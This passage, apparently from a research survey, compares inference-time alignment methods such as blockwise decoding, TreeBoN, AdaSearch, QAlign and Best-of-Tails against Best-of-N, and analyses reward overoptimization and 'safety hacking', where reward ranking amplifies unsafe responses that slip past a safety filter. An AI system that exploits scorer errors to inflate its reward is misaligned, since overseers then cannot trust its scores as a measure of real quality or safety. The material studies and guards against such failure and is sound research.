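The methods tied in two other tests. The first applied the CD-Q scorer to a different language model without retraining the scorer. The second started from a model already trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and used K = 4 for both methods.

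### Why blocks need fewer samples

Blockwise decoding makes a new selection for every block, so its effect builds up over the response. Mudgal and colleagues bound the total KL divergence by multiplying the usual Best-of-K bound by the number of blocks:

KL divergence ≤ (log K − (K − 1)/K) × number of blocks

For a response of 256 tokens, the bound in nats is:

| Block length | Number of blocks | K = 4 | K = 16 |
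|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens (Best-of-K) | 1 | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| 64 tokens | 4 | 2.55 | 7.34 |
| 32 tokens | 8 | 5.09 | 14.68 |
| 16 tokens | 16 | 10.18 | 29.36 |

With blocks of 16 tokens, K = 4 allows a divergence of about 10.2 nats, compared with 1.84 for Best-of-16, and generates a quarter as much text. Best-of-N would need about 72,000 samples to allow the same divergence.

This also explains the result on response length. Three blocks with K = 6 allow 2.88 nats, and Best-of-50 allows 2.93. Sampling six candidates per block can therefore match sampling 50 whole responses if a response has about three blocks.

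The limit on individual responses loosens even more. Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely. Blockwise decoding with K = 4 can make each block at most four times as likely, so over 16 blocks it can make a response up to about 4.3 billion times as likely. It can therefore produce very rare responses, including ones whose scores are far too high.

Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to divergences below 10 nats because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point. With K = 4 and 16 blocks, the upper bound on divergence is right at this limit, but the actual divergence may be well below it, especially if the opening of a response largely determines the rest and later candidates are nearly identical.

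The best block length depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks generally gave lower win rates at the same KL divergence, but shorter blocks permit more divergence at the same K and so can produce higher scores. They did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens because the savings over Best-of-K would disappear.

### Blocks of 16 tokens against whole responses

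*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) presents RMOD, a method for balancing several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For each block of text, RMOD draws K candidates and predicts how each would eventually score on every goal. It then gives more weight to the goals with the lowest predicted scores and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted total.

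They used a language model with 2 billion parameters, 1,024 conversation prompts and responses of up to 256 tokens. The table shows the reward for whichever goal did worse:

| K | Blocks of 16 tokens | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.27 | 0.80 |

With four candidates per block, RMOD scored 0.95, clearly above the 0.80 for Best-of-16. But the two reward models that graded the responses had also supplied the training data for RMOD's predictions, so the grading was not independent of the method. A method with more room to raise these scores should raise them, whether or not the responses are better.

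Son and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an independent judge, rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They counted a win when a response's lower rating beat that of a response from the unmodified model. With K = 16 for all methods, the results were:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| RMOD, blocks of 16 tokens | 59.1% |
| Best-of-16, ranked by helpfulness | 58.5% |
| Blocks of 16 tokens, equal weight on both goals | 57.6% |
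| Best-of-16, equal weight on both goals | 57.0% |
| Best-of-16, ranked by the lower of the two rewards | 52.6% |
| Best-of-16, ranked by harmlessness | 51.1% |

RMOD's lead over the best version of Best-of-16 is 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error for 1,024 prompts. Best-of-4 ranked by helpfulness also reached 58.2%. RMOD clearly beat the version of Best-of-16 with the most similar aim, which ranks responses by the lower of their two rewards. GPT-4o rated RMOD only at K = 16, so no independent judge has confirmed that four candidates per block are better than 16 whole responses.

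Blockwise decoding was also slower at the same K because it has to stop and score the candidates after every block. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens and Best-of-16 took 1.0 second, although both generate about the same amount of text.

### Why unfinished responses are hard to score

Developers usually train reward models on complete responses. Using one to score an unfinished response creates a distribution shift, meaning that the model has to judge a kind of text that was missing from its training data. The problem develops in four steps:

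1. The scorer reads a response that stops in the middle. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model always has to judge text it has never seen. Cutting responses short makes the new text differ from the training data in a systematic way.
2. The score partly reflects where the text was cut. A sentence that introduces a formula is a bad place for a complete answer to end, but a perfectly good place for an unfinished one to pause.
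3. The search discards the low-scoring text, along with every good response that could have followed from it.
4. The language model continues from the text that the scorer preferred. All later candidates inherit any mistake in it, and the scorer then chooses among them.

In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024, a different team from the one behind SAFFRON-1) give an example of the second step. They scored an explanation of statistical variance after each sentence. The score fell by 6.13 points after the words "you can use the following formula:" and rose by 4.12 when the text began defining the symbols. A search that paused after the colon could have discarded a good explanation.

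Small errors can add up over many steps. If each of 16 choices had an independent 5% chance of discarding every path to a good response, a path to one would remain after all 16 only 44% of the time. Best-of-N applies the scorer only after generation has finished, so a scoring error can still lead to a bad selection but cannot change the candidates themselves.

Training a scorer on partial text helps but does not remove the problem. A prefix scorer like the one in Controlled Decoding predicts the reward if the language model continues without further guidance. In a search, the scorer keeps selecting blocks, so its prediction is for a slightly different process from the one that produces the final text.

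Studies disagree about how badly ordinary reward models do on partial text. Qiu, Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores after a third of the response and final scores, but they used only one prompt. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) used 50 prompts, a different reward model and responses of up to four 32-token blocks. They found a correlation of 0.51 after the first block, rising to 0.97 after the third.

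The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because three-quarters of a full-length response is already fixed by then. The first block's correlation of 0.51 matters more, because the choice of first block affects everything after it. At that correlation, the early score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the final score. If the calculation pooled different prompts, some of that quarter may come from differences between prompts, which don't help a search choose among responses to the same prompt.

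### TreeBoN: a better guide for the search

TreeBoN combines tree search with Best-of-N and uses a different scorer for partial text. In its standard setting it works as follows:

1. Write the first quarter of 128 responses.
2. Score them and keep the best 32.
3. Write four continuations of each, which brings the total back to 128.
4. Repeat until the responses are complete, then let an ordinary reward model choose the winner.

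In this setup, TreeBoN generates as many tokens as Best-of-128. It scores partial responses by comparing a language model before and after DPO training on preferences. A token raises the score if the DPO-trained model assigns it a higher probability than the original model does, and earlier tokens have more weight. Because this method scores every token, it suits partial text better than a reward model trained on complete responses.

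GPT-4 compared TreeBoN's responses with those of Best-of-128 on 100 prompts from each of four collections, with three runs each. GPT-4 played no part in the selection, so the judge was independent. With the better of two DPO models as the guide, TreeBoN's win rates were:

| Prompts | Up to 192 tokens | Up to 384 tokens | Up to 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TutorEval (science questions) | 65.0% | 65.1% | 55.9% |
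| AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | 63.7% | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless conversation) | 63.1% | 62.8% | 57.6% |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | 60.7% | 59.7% | 54.7% |

Each figure has a standard error of just under three percentage points. The advantage was clear for shorter responses and smaller at 768 tokens. It disappeared with the other DPO model, where win rates at 768 tokens ranged from 46.6% to 51.9%.

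To find out what caused the improvement, Qiu, Lu and colleagues changed the tree and the scorer separately. These are the win rates against ordinary Best-of-128 on AlpacaFarm, again with the better DPO model:

| Method | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with the ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Best-of-128 with the weighted DPO score | 60.1% | 56.9% | 58.3% | 54.9% |
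| Tree search with the weighted DPO score | 63.7% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 58.2% |

Tree search with an ordinary reward model was no better than Best-of-N. Much of TreeBoN's advantage came from its new scorer, which also improved Best-of-N. Tree search added another two to six points. None of these differences is clear on its own, but they all favor tree search.

The DPO model that guides the search is better aligned than the model that writes the responses. An operator with such a model could sample responses from it directly, but the conversation tests do not compare TreeBoN with Best-of-N applied to the DPO model's own responses.

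SBoN and CARDS, two other methods that save compute by dropping weak responses early, score partial text with ordinary reward models. They tied with Best-of-16 when using about the same number of tokens, winning between 48.8% and 51.0% of comparisons. TreeBoN won 63.2% at 192 tokens and 55.2% at 384.

TreeBoN also won 54.5% of comparisons against Best-of-128 when it used only eight starting responses, or about 6% of the compute. This is less impressive than it seems, because TreeBoN won a similar 56.4% against Best-of-8. Going from 8 to 128 samples seems to have improved ordinary Best-of-N very little, as judged by GPT-4.

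### AdaSearch: more samples at the start

Quamar and colleagues propose AdaSearch, a form of blockwise decoding that divides its sampling budget unevenly among blocks. One version draws 64 candidates for the first block, then 32, 16 and 8 for the next three. The total is 120 blocks, as much text as 30 full four-block responses. The idea is that the opening often determines whether a response complies with a harmful request. The researchers found that the variance of the reward scores fell by almost half between the first block and the second, so choosing carefully helped more at the start.

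The tests covered eight language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1, which was independent of the scorers, compared each method's responses with those the same tested model gave without any selection. The table averages the published win rates over the eight models, and its last column also averages them over three rates of decrease.

| Task | Best-of-30 | Equal budget for every block | More samples at the start |
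|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 70.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| Harmlessness (HarmfulQA) | 79.1% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Positive film reviews | 80.8% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.1% | 62.8% | 64.4% |

Guided search beat best-of-N on all four tasks, and most of the improvement came from working in blocks. Giving more samples to early blocks added one to two points. On every task, favoring later blocks gave worse results than dividing the samples equally, which supports the idea that openings matter most.

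The harmlessness results are among the best evidence that search helps with safety, but GPT-4.1 was told to judge the responses only on how harmless and non-toxic they were, so an evasive reply could beat a useful one. The scorer was an ordinary reward model with 0.3 billion parameters, so frequent scoring took little compute. The responses were at most 128 tokens long, and the prompts did not include jailbreaks.

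The extra selection also moved the output much further from the reference model. The blockwise upper bound on divergence is 2.4 nats for Best-of-30, 9.7 for four blocks with 30 candidates each, and 8.7 for the uneven schedule. The uneven schedule did slightly better than the equal one with a smaller bound.

The largest improvement was on school mathematics with Mistral-7B, where the win rate rose from 53.7% for Best-of-30 to 77.2% for AdaSearch. Search with an equal budget for every block reached 74.3%, so the uneven schedule accounted for only about three points of the gain.

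These are preference rates, not the share of problems solved. GPT-4.1 favoured correct answers, but when both were correct, it was instructed to strongly prefer the longer, more detailed one. When both were wrong, it chose the one with more systematic reasoning. Some of the 23 points may therefore come from better presentation.

The results for the weaker models suggest a problem with the scorer. With Llama 2 7B, GPT-4.1 preferred Best-of-30 to a single unselected answer only 32% of the time, and AdaSearch only 40% of the time. With DeepSeek-7B and Pythia-6.9B, it also judged the answers chosen by either method to be worse than an unselected one. This may be because the process reward model scored each step at a marker, which a program could insert only where it recognised a numbered step, and some models did not number their steps.

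The methods generated the same amount of text but differed in how much scoring they required. The mathematics scorer had 7 billion parameters, about as many as the language models. For a full-length answer of 256 tokens, excluding the prompt, the scorer processes 7,680 tokens under Best-of-30. If it reprocesses the whole answer after each block, it processes 19,200 tokens when samples are spread evenly across blocks and 13,312 under the uneven schedule. Total computation would then be about 75% and 37% higher, respectively, than for Best-of-30. The uneven schedule requires less scoring than the even one because it puts most of the samples at the start, when the text is still short.

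### Reasoning tests with known answers

Mathematics problems make it possible to count correct answers, so no language model has to judge the result. Qiu, Lu and colleagues compared TreeBoN with Best-of-N on 100 GSM8K problems in each of three runs. Both methods used the same process reward model. The table shows the share of problems solved:

| Model and number of samples | Best-of-N, 192 tokens | TreeBoN, 192 tokens | Best-of-N, 384 tokens | TreeBoN, 384 tokens |
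|---|---|---|---|---|
| First DPO model, N = 32 | 45.7% | 50.3% | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| First DPO model, N = 128 | 43.7% | 51.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Second DPO model, N = 32 | 26.7% | 26.3% | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Second DPO model, N = 128 | 24.7% | 25.7% | 91.3% | 90.0% |

Search helped one model when the limit was 192 tokens, which was too short for many solutions. When the models had enough tokens to finish, Best-of-N was slightly ahead in all four comparisons. Doubling the length limit improved accuracy far more than search did.

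An earlier set of runs without the process reward model was more favourable to search. At a limit of 576 tokens, TreeBoN solved 73% of the problems and Best-of-128 solved 64%. At 768 tokens, they solved 67% and 65%. A real advantage would probably not shrink so much with a slightly higher limit, so some of the nine-point gap may be due to chance.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* had already found that whether guided search beats Best-of-N depends on the compute budget and the difficulty of the problem. Beam search beat Best-of-N on small budgets but lost its advantage on large ones. Beam search did best on moderately difficult problems. On easy problems, more search could lower accuracy by exploiting mistakes in the process reward model.

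Wei and colleagues describe the same risk more generally in their 2026 survey. They cite 2024 work by Chen and colleagues on how the value of tree search depends on the discriminator, the model that tells good plans from bad ones. When its scores are only weakly related to correctness, search exploits the errors, and more computation can make the results worse. They also report that large budgets do little for short or easy problems.

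### When search is worth the extra work

The case for search is strongest when a program can check the final result, as in mathematics and coding. Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search routinely improves results in these areas by 10% to 40% over greedy decoding, which produces a single answer by always taking the most probable next token. The gain over Best-of-N with the same checker would be smaller, because Best-of-N can use the checker too.

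If only the final result can be checked, the search method should not depend heavily on intermediate scores. Monte Carlo tree search can judge early steps by their final outcomes, so it is more robust when a good answer has an unpromising beginning. In some newer methods, every point in the tree is a complete solution, and the search criticises and rewrites one solution to reach the next. A scorer trained on complete responses then doesn't have to score partial ones, although repeated rewriting still creates many chances for scoring errors.

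Scoring also has to use little enough computation to leave some for exploration. Across the studies that Wei and colleagues reviewed, devoting roughly 20% to 30% of the computation to evaluation gave reliable improvements.

Search is also more useful when good responses are too rare for independent sampling to find. It adds little when a few samples already include several good responses, as in the GSM8K tests where responses had enough room to finish.

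An operator who expects many similar requests can also use search to produce training data instead of running it for every answer. Son and colleagues trained their language model on RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts. In GPT-4o's ratings, single responses from the trained model had a win rate of 57.9%, compared with 59.1% for RMOD, and took about a tenth as long to generate.

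## Experiments that increase the number of samples until quality falls

Resampling and search both depend on the scorer, and some experiments measure how far a scorer can be trusted. Experimenters keep the reference model and the scorer fixed, raise N, and record the proxy reward of the selected responses along with an independent measure of their quality, such as a stronger reward model or an answer key. The average proxy reward always rises with N, because a larger sample has a higher maximum. Quality usually rises at first and then levels off or falls. Most of these experiments use everyday instructions or mathematics problems instead of attacks, because quality is easier to measure there.

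### The "gold" reward model, 2022

Fitting a curve to true quality takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then ran Best-of-N with each proxy on responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

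One formula fitted the results for every proxy:

gold reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and gold reward is the improvement over the reference model in standard deviations. The coefficient α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the scorer's errors catch up. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The table shows two illustrative scorers, both with α = 1:

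| N | Gold reward, β = 0.25 | Gold reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 148 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

With the better scorer, quality peaks at about N = 148, but the peak is so broad that Best-of-16 already gets 90% of the gain and Best-of-1,000 loses only 5%. Doubling β moves the peak to about N = 6, and Best-of-148 is then no better than a single draw. A small N is therefore a precaution that gives up little of the gain when the scorer's quality is unknown.

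Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results of a new experiment that went up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher peak gold rewards. More training data also raised gold reward and brought it closer to the proxy reward, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold reward than one pass, while four times as many comparisons gave a much higher one.

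Using a better reference model did not prevent the harm from a bad scorer. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its responses were better to begin with. Its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Quality also rose and then fell under reinforcement learning against the proxies, which used far more KL divergence than Best-of-N but reached a higher peak.

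The gold model is itself a reward model built on GPT-3, so it may share some of the proxies' mistakes. In that case, quality as judged by people would fall earlier than the experiment shows. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what human annotators choose and what they want.

### Why the highest score is often a mistake

A high score is usually part quality and part luck. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of a response is then a fixed fraction of its score above the average:

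variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If true quality and the scorer's error have equal variance, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, so more samples still help. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error makes the scores too high but cannot make quality fall.

Quality falls only if the proxy's errors become more serious near the top of the ranking. Unfamiliar text is one source of such errors. A proxy trained on 90,000 pairs has 180,000 responses in its training data, and only about 180 of them rank in the top thousandth for their prompts. Best-of-1,000 picks its winner from that top thousandth 63% of the time. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It learns to reward length, even in answers far longer than any in that data. They think failures of this type explain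 most of β.

Heavy-tailed errors, where very large ones are rare but not negligible, have the same effect. In the following example, two scorers rate responses whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The first adds a normally distributed error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The second scores 999 responses in 1,000 exactly right but, regardless of quality, overrates one in 1,000 by at least 10 points, one in 10,000 by at least 100, and so on.

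| N | Normal errors: average winning score | Normal errors: true quality | Heavy-tailed errors: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 128 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Quality keeps improving as N grows if the errors are normal, but if they are heavy-tailed, it peaks near N = 130 and then falls to the level of a random draw, because the response with the largest error almost always wins. The typical winning score still rises, from about 14 at N = 1,000 to about 140 at N = 10,000.

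The usual accuracy test, which compares two random responses, would favour the wrong scorer for large N. The scorer with normal errors ranks the worse response higher 25% of the time, while the scorer with heavy-tailed errors does so only 0.1% of the time. The example is fairly mild because its errors are unrelated to quality. If the scorer's worst errors were mostly on harmful responses, quality would fall below that of a random draw.

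### How more preference data raises the peak

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. For each proxy, they used the N that gave the highest gold reward, so their results show the best performance Best-of-N reached with that proxy.

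This peak grew linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for one based on log M, 80.3% for √M, and 57.1% for M. Only the results for larger proxies provided enough evidence to prefer √(log M) over log M. The pattern also held, though slightly less closely, when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

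Aouad and colleagues derive the same relationship from a simple model in which quality follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces limits the gain, so more sampling cannot help if there are too few comparisons, and more comparisons cannot help if N is too small.

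Data has sharply diminishing returns. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2, a 37% increase for 500 times as much data. A small p lowers the limit. In this model, a small p naturally represents prompts about which the comparisons contain little information, such as, possibly, a new kind of jailbreak.

The researchers recommend letting the KL divergence grow in line with log(pM). For Best-of-N, this means raising N roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, M. The rule doesn't give a starting value for N, because p is unknown in practice.

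### Methods meant to prevent the fall

Several newer methods try to keep quality from falling as computation increases. Papers often compare them with Best-of-N at a single large N, as Huang and colleagues did with InferenceTimePessimism. The choice of N matters because Best-of-N is much easier to beat after its quality has fallen than at its peak.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect score too far must reduce true quality. It offers two remedies. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples and nearly achieves the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence when rewards are uniformly distributed. HedgeTune searches for the value of a setting, such as N, that gives the highest true quality.

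The paper reports that these hedging strategies clearly outperformed standard Best-of-N with little extra computation. HedgeTune can be used to tune Best-of-N, so its success is a reason to choose N carefully, but it does not show that a different method beats Best-of-N once N is well chosen.

#### QAlign

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, replace independent draws with a chain of revisions. Their method, QAlign, works as follows:

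1. Start with an ordinary response from the reference model.
2. Pick a random position in it, keep the text before that position, and have the model rewrite the rest.
3. Accept the new version with probability e^((new score − old score)/β) × (old length/new length), or with certainty if this exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old version.
4. Repeat many times, then return the final answer that occurs most often in the chain. For open-ended tasks, return the response most similar to the others.

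With β = 1 and equal lengths, QAlign accepts 37% of revisions that score one point lower. As the chain grows, the distribution of its responses approaches a fixed target that balances the score against the reference model's probabilities. Best-of-N has no fixed target, because each increase in N favours high scores more strongly.

The test most relevant to alignment used Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with a general-purpose reward model. Each method had 1,024 samples per question. The table shows accuracy on two sets of math problems and the average over five benchmarks, which also covered general knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following.

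| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 74.3% | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Majority vote, weighted by reward | 85.2% | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Majority vote, no reward model | 86.3% | 49.4% | 62.3% |
| QAlign | 87.8% | 58.0% | 67.1% |

QAlign beat Best-of-N by 13.6 points on average, but this comparison used too large an N. Faria and Smith found that Best-of-N began to get worse at a lower budget here than in their other main experiment, which used a reward model trained specifically for mathematics. In that experiment, Best-of-N was ahead of QAlign on GSM8K at some budgets before its error rate began to rise. The results show that QAlign holds up better at large budgets, but leave open whether it beats Best-of-N at the best N.

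Much of the gap also comes from voting. A plain majority vote, which does not use the reward model, beat Best-of-1,024 by 8.8 points. That part of the advantage would not carry over to jailbreaks, where voting favours compliance.

Faria and Smith's mathematics suggests that a well-chosen N would narrow the rest of the gap. They show that if rewards are roughly normally distributed, Best-of-N approximates the kind of distribution that QAlign samples from, with a β that shrinks as N grows. By their formula, β is about 0.62 standard deviations of the reward at N = 16 and 0.32 at N = 1,024. Choosing N is therefore much like choosing β, which they set in advance so that QAlign would accept about half of its revisions. QAlign also has to make its revisions one after another, whereas Best-of-N can draw all its samples at once.

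#### Best-of-Tails

A fixed degree of caution may suit some prompts and not others. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it for each prompt according to the scores of the sampled responses. When high scores are scarce, the method strongly favours the top responses, much as Best-of-N does. When many responses score close to the maximum, it moves towards InferenceTimePessimism's more cautious weighting. The paper calls the second case a heavy tail, meaning in the distribution of scores, whereas the earlier example concerned the distribution of errors.

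The method measures how crowded the top is with a statistic called the Hill estimator, κ. It rescales scores to run from 0 to 1, takes the best K of them, and compares each one's distance from 1 with that of the next score down the list:

κ = average of log((1 − score ranked K + 1) / (1 − score))

Suppose K = 4 and the top five scores for one prompt are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Then κ is about 0.81. If the top five for a second prompt are 0.32, 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.29, κ is only about 0.03. The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.89 for the first prompt and 1.20 for the second. The method picks a response at random, using weights that grow exponentially with the score at α = 1 and linearly at α = 2.

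Hsu and colleagues tested N from 1 to 1,024 on three sets of mathematics and science questions, with three reference models and four reward models. They also tested a set of everyday instructions with a fourth reference model. As N grew, Best-of-N often improved and then got worse, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails usually avoided both problems.

It beats Best-of-N more consistently when N is too large than when N is at its best value. At the best N, Hsu and colleagues report that it beat every other method in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B with a 2-billion-parameter reward model on hard mathematics, but only matched Best-of-N or InferenceTimePessimism in others.

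Best-of-Tails also makes the choice of N less critical, but the operator has to set K, κ₀ and a temperature that controls the overall strength of selection. The Hill estimator is unreliable with fewer than about 50 samples and can be inaccurate when the score distribution has several peaks. Safety scores may well have two peaks, one for refusals and one for responses that comply.

A deeper limitation is that Best-of-Tails uses only proxy scores. If two scorers gave identical scores for a prompt, one because the top responses really are excellent and the other because it overrates them, Best-of-Tails would treat both cases the same way.

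### Choosing N when the score cannot reveal it

The same limitation applies to choosing N for ordinary Best-of-N. The proxy reward is always highest at the largest N, so finding the N where quality peaks requires some measure of true quality.

HedgeTune needs that measure for every response it samples. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, the October 2026 method for choosing N from past traffic, needs it for only one response per prompt. Its main experiment has 3,973 prompts with 512 responses each, so it needs 3,973 labels, while HedgeTune would need about 2 million. A label can be a correctness check, a customer's rating or, in an extension of the method, a person's choice between two responses.

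The method uses a separate predictor, trained on another 3,500 prompts, to estimate the quality of the response Best-of-N would pick. It then uses the labelled responses, weighted by rank, to correct the predictor's average error, so the final estimate is right on average even if the predictor is poor.

The experiment used school math problems, three reference models and two scorers. In each of 100 runs, the method received one label per prompt and chose an N of up to 256. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with a single draw, in percentage points. "Harm" is the share of runs in which the chosen N was worse than a single draw.

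| Scorer and reference model | Always N = 256 | N with the highest estimate | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak scorer, Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +4.5 (no harm) | +4.0 (no harm) |
| Weak scorer, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | −0.1 (53% harm) | −0.1 (12% harm) |
| Weak scorer, Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | −0.8 (73% harm) | −0.2 (14% harm) |
| Strong scorer, Gemma-2-2B | +23.7 | +22.9 (no harm) | +20.6 (no harm) |
| Strong scorer, Llama-3.2-3B | +15.9 | +15.1 (no harm) | +14.1 (no harm) |
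| Strong scorer, Qwen3.5-4B | +3.1 | +2.9 (no harm) | +2.2 (no harm) |

The cautious rule, which raises N only when the data clearly support an improvement, worked as intended with the weak scorer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the best choice was not to select, and the rule usually made that choice. With the strong scorer, always using N = 256 gave the best results, and the cautious rule scored between 0.9 and 3.1 points lower. Replacing the weak scorer with the strong one made far more difference than any rule for choosing N.

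The cautious rule still chose a harmful N in 12% to 14% of runs for two of the models, although in theory, with enough data, it should do so at most 5% of the time. The main reason is that the estimates are imprecise at large N. At N = 256, the 3,973 labels give only as much information after weighting as about 25 labels would. For Qwen3.5-4B with the weak scorer, the 95% confidence interval at N = 256 was 22 points wide on average, too wide to detect a loss of 1.5 points. It also contained the true value only 85% of the time.

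If an operator can collect new labels, it is simpler to run Best-of-N at a few values of N and label the winners. Splitting about 4,000 labels among four values would give 1,000 for each, enough to measure accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. Reusing old labels is mainly useful when new ones are expensive or slow to collect.

This shortage matters even more for rare safety failures. If 1% of the responses selected at N = 256 were harmful, a sample of 25 would contain no harmful response 78% of the time. Even 1,000 labelled selections would include only about ten harmful responses, so an increase from 1% to 1.5% could easily go unnoticed.

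## Tests that combine a safety filter with reward ranking

In constrained Best-of-N, the reward model ranks every response that passes the safety filter, including unsafe ones the filter missed, so combining two fairly accurate scorers can still be unsafe. Wachi and colleagues analysed this problem in August 2026 and measured it on adversarial prompts. Drawing more responses made the answers less safe with one reward model and safer with another.

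### How safety hacking happens

Safety hacking means returning a response that passes the learned safety filter but breaks the true safety standard. Abstaining never counts as safety hacking. The failure has two stages, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination and amplification.

The filter causes contamination by letting some unsafe responses pass, and these make up a share κ of all the passing responses to a prompt. A system that chose at random among the passing responses would fail at exactly this rate, the fixed floor described earlier. The reward model causes amplification if unsafe responses tend to get high scores, because ranking then returns them more often than random choice would.

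In the simplest case, every response passes the filter, a fraction ε of them are unsafe, and the reward model scores the unsafe ones above all the safe ones. Constrained Best-of-N then fails whenever it draws at least one unsafe response:

failure rate = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

With ε = 0.01, the failure rate is 1% for a single draw, 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

This failure would be hard to detect from the two scorers' average errors. In this example, the filter's root-mean-square error is b√ε, where b is the minimum safety score. The reward model's is ξ√ε, where ξ is the lead it gives to unsafe responses. Even a tiny lead is enough for an unsafe response to be selected. With ε = 0.0001, b = 0.95 and ξ = 0.1, the errors are only 0.0095 and 0.001. Yet at N = 256 the system would fail 2.5% of the time, about 250 times as often as with a single draw.

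### Why the highest scores matter most

Real reward models rarely put every unsafe response above every safe one. When they don't, the outcome depends on which kind of response is more likely to get an extremely high score.

For any score t, let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let Ψ_B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe response. Among N draws, the expected numbers of such responses are N·Ψ_A(t) and N·Ψ_B(t). Wachi and colleagues prove that the failure rate approaches 100% if there is a cutoff t_N, which can change with N, such that

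N·Ψ_A(t_N) → 0 and N·Ψ_B(t_N) → ∞

As N grows, the system becomes less likely to draw a safe response that scores above the cutoff, and it draws more unsafe responses that do. In this case, the unsafe responses have a heavier upper tail than the safe ones.

A related result applies at any N. If the system draws on average at most 0.1 safe responses and at least 3 unsafe responses above some cutoff, it fails at least 85% of the time. If it draws on average at least 3 safe responses and at most 0.1 unsafe responses above the cutoff, it fails at most 15% of the time.

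If the reward model's errors are normally distributed but vary more on unsafe responses than on safe ones, an unsafe response will eventually score highest as N grows, even if unsafe responses are rare and score lower on average. The theorem does not give the N at which this happens, which may be far larger than anyone would use.

### A simulation with known answers

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation, where they could set the true safety and quality of every response. Each sampled response had a 39% chance of being safe and passing the filter, a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60% chance of being rejected. Safe responses had a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's scores were correct on average for both kinds, but their errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe responses and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

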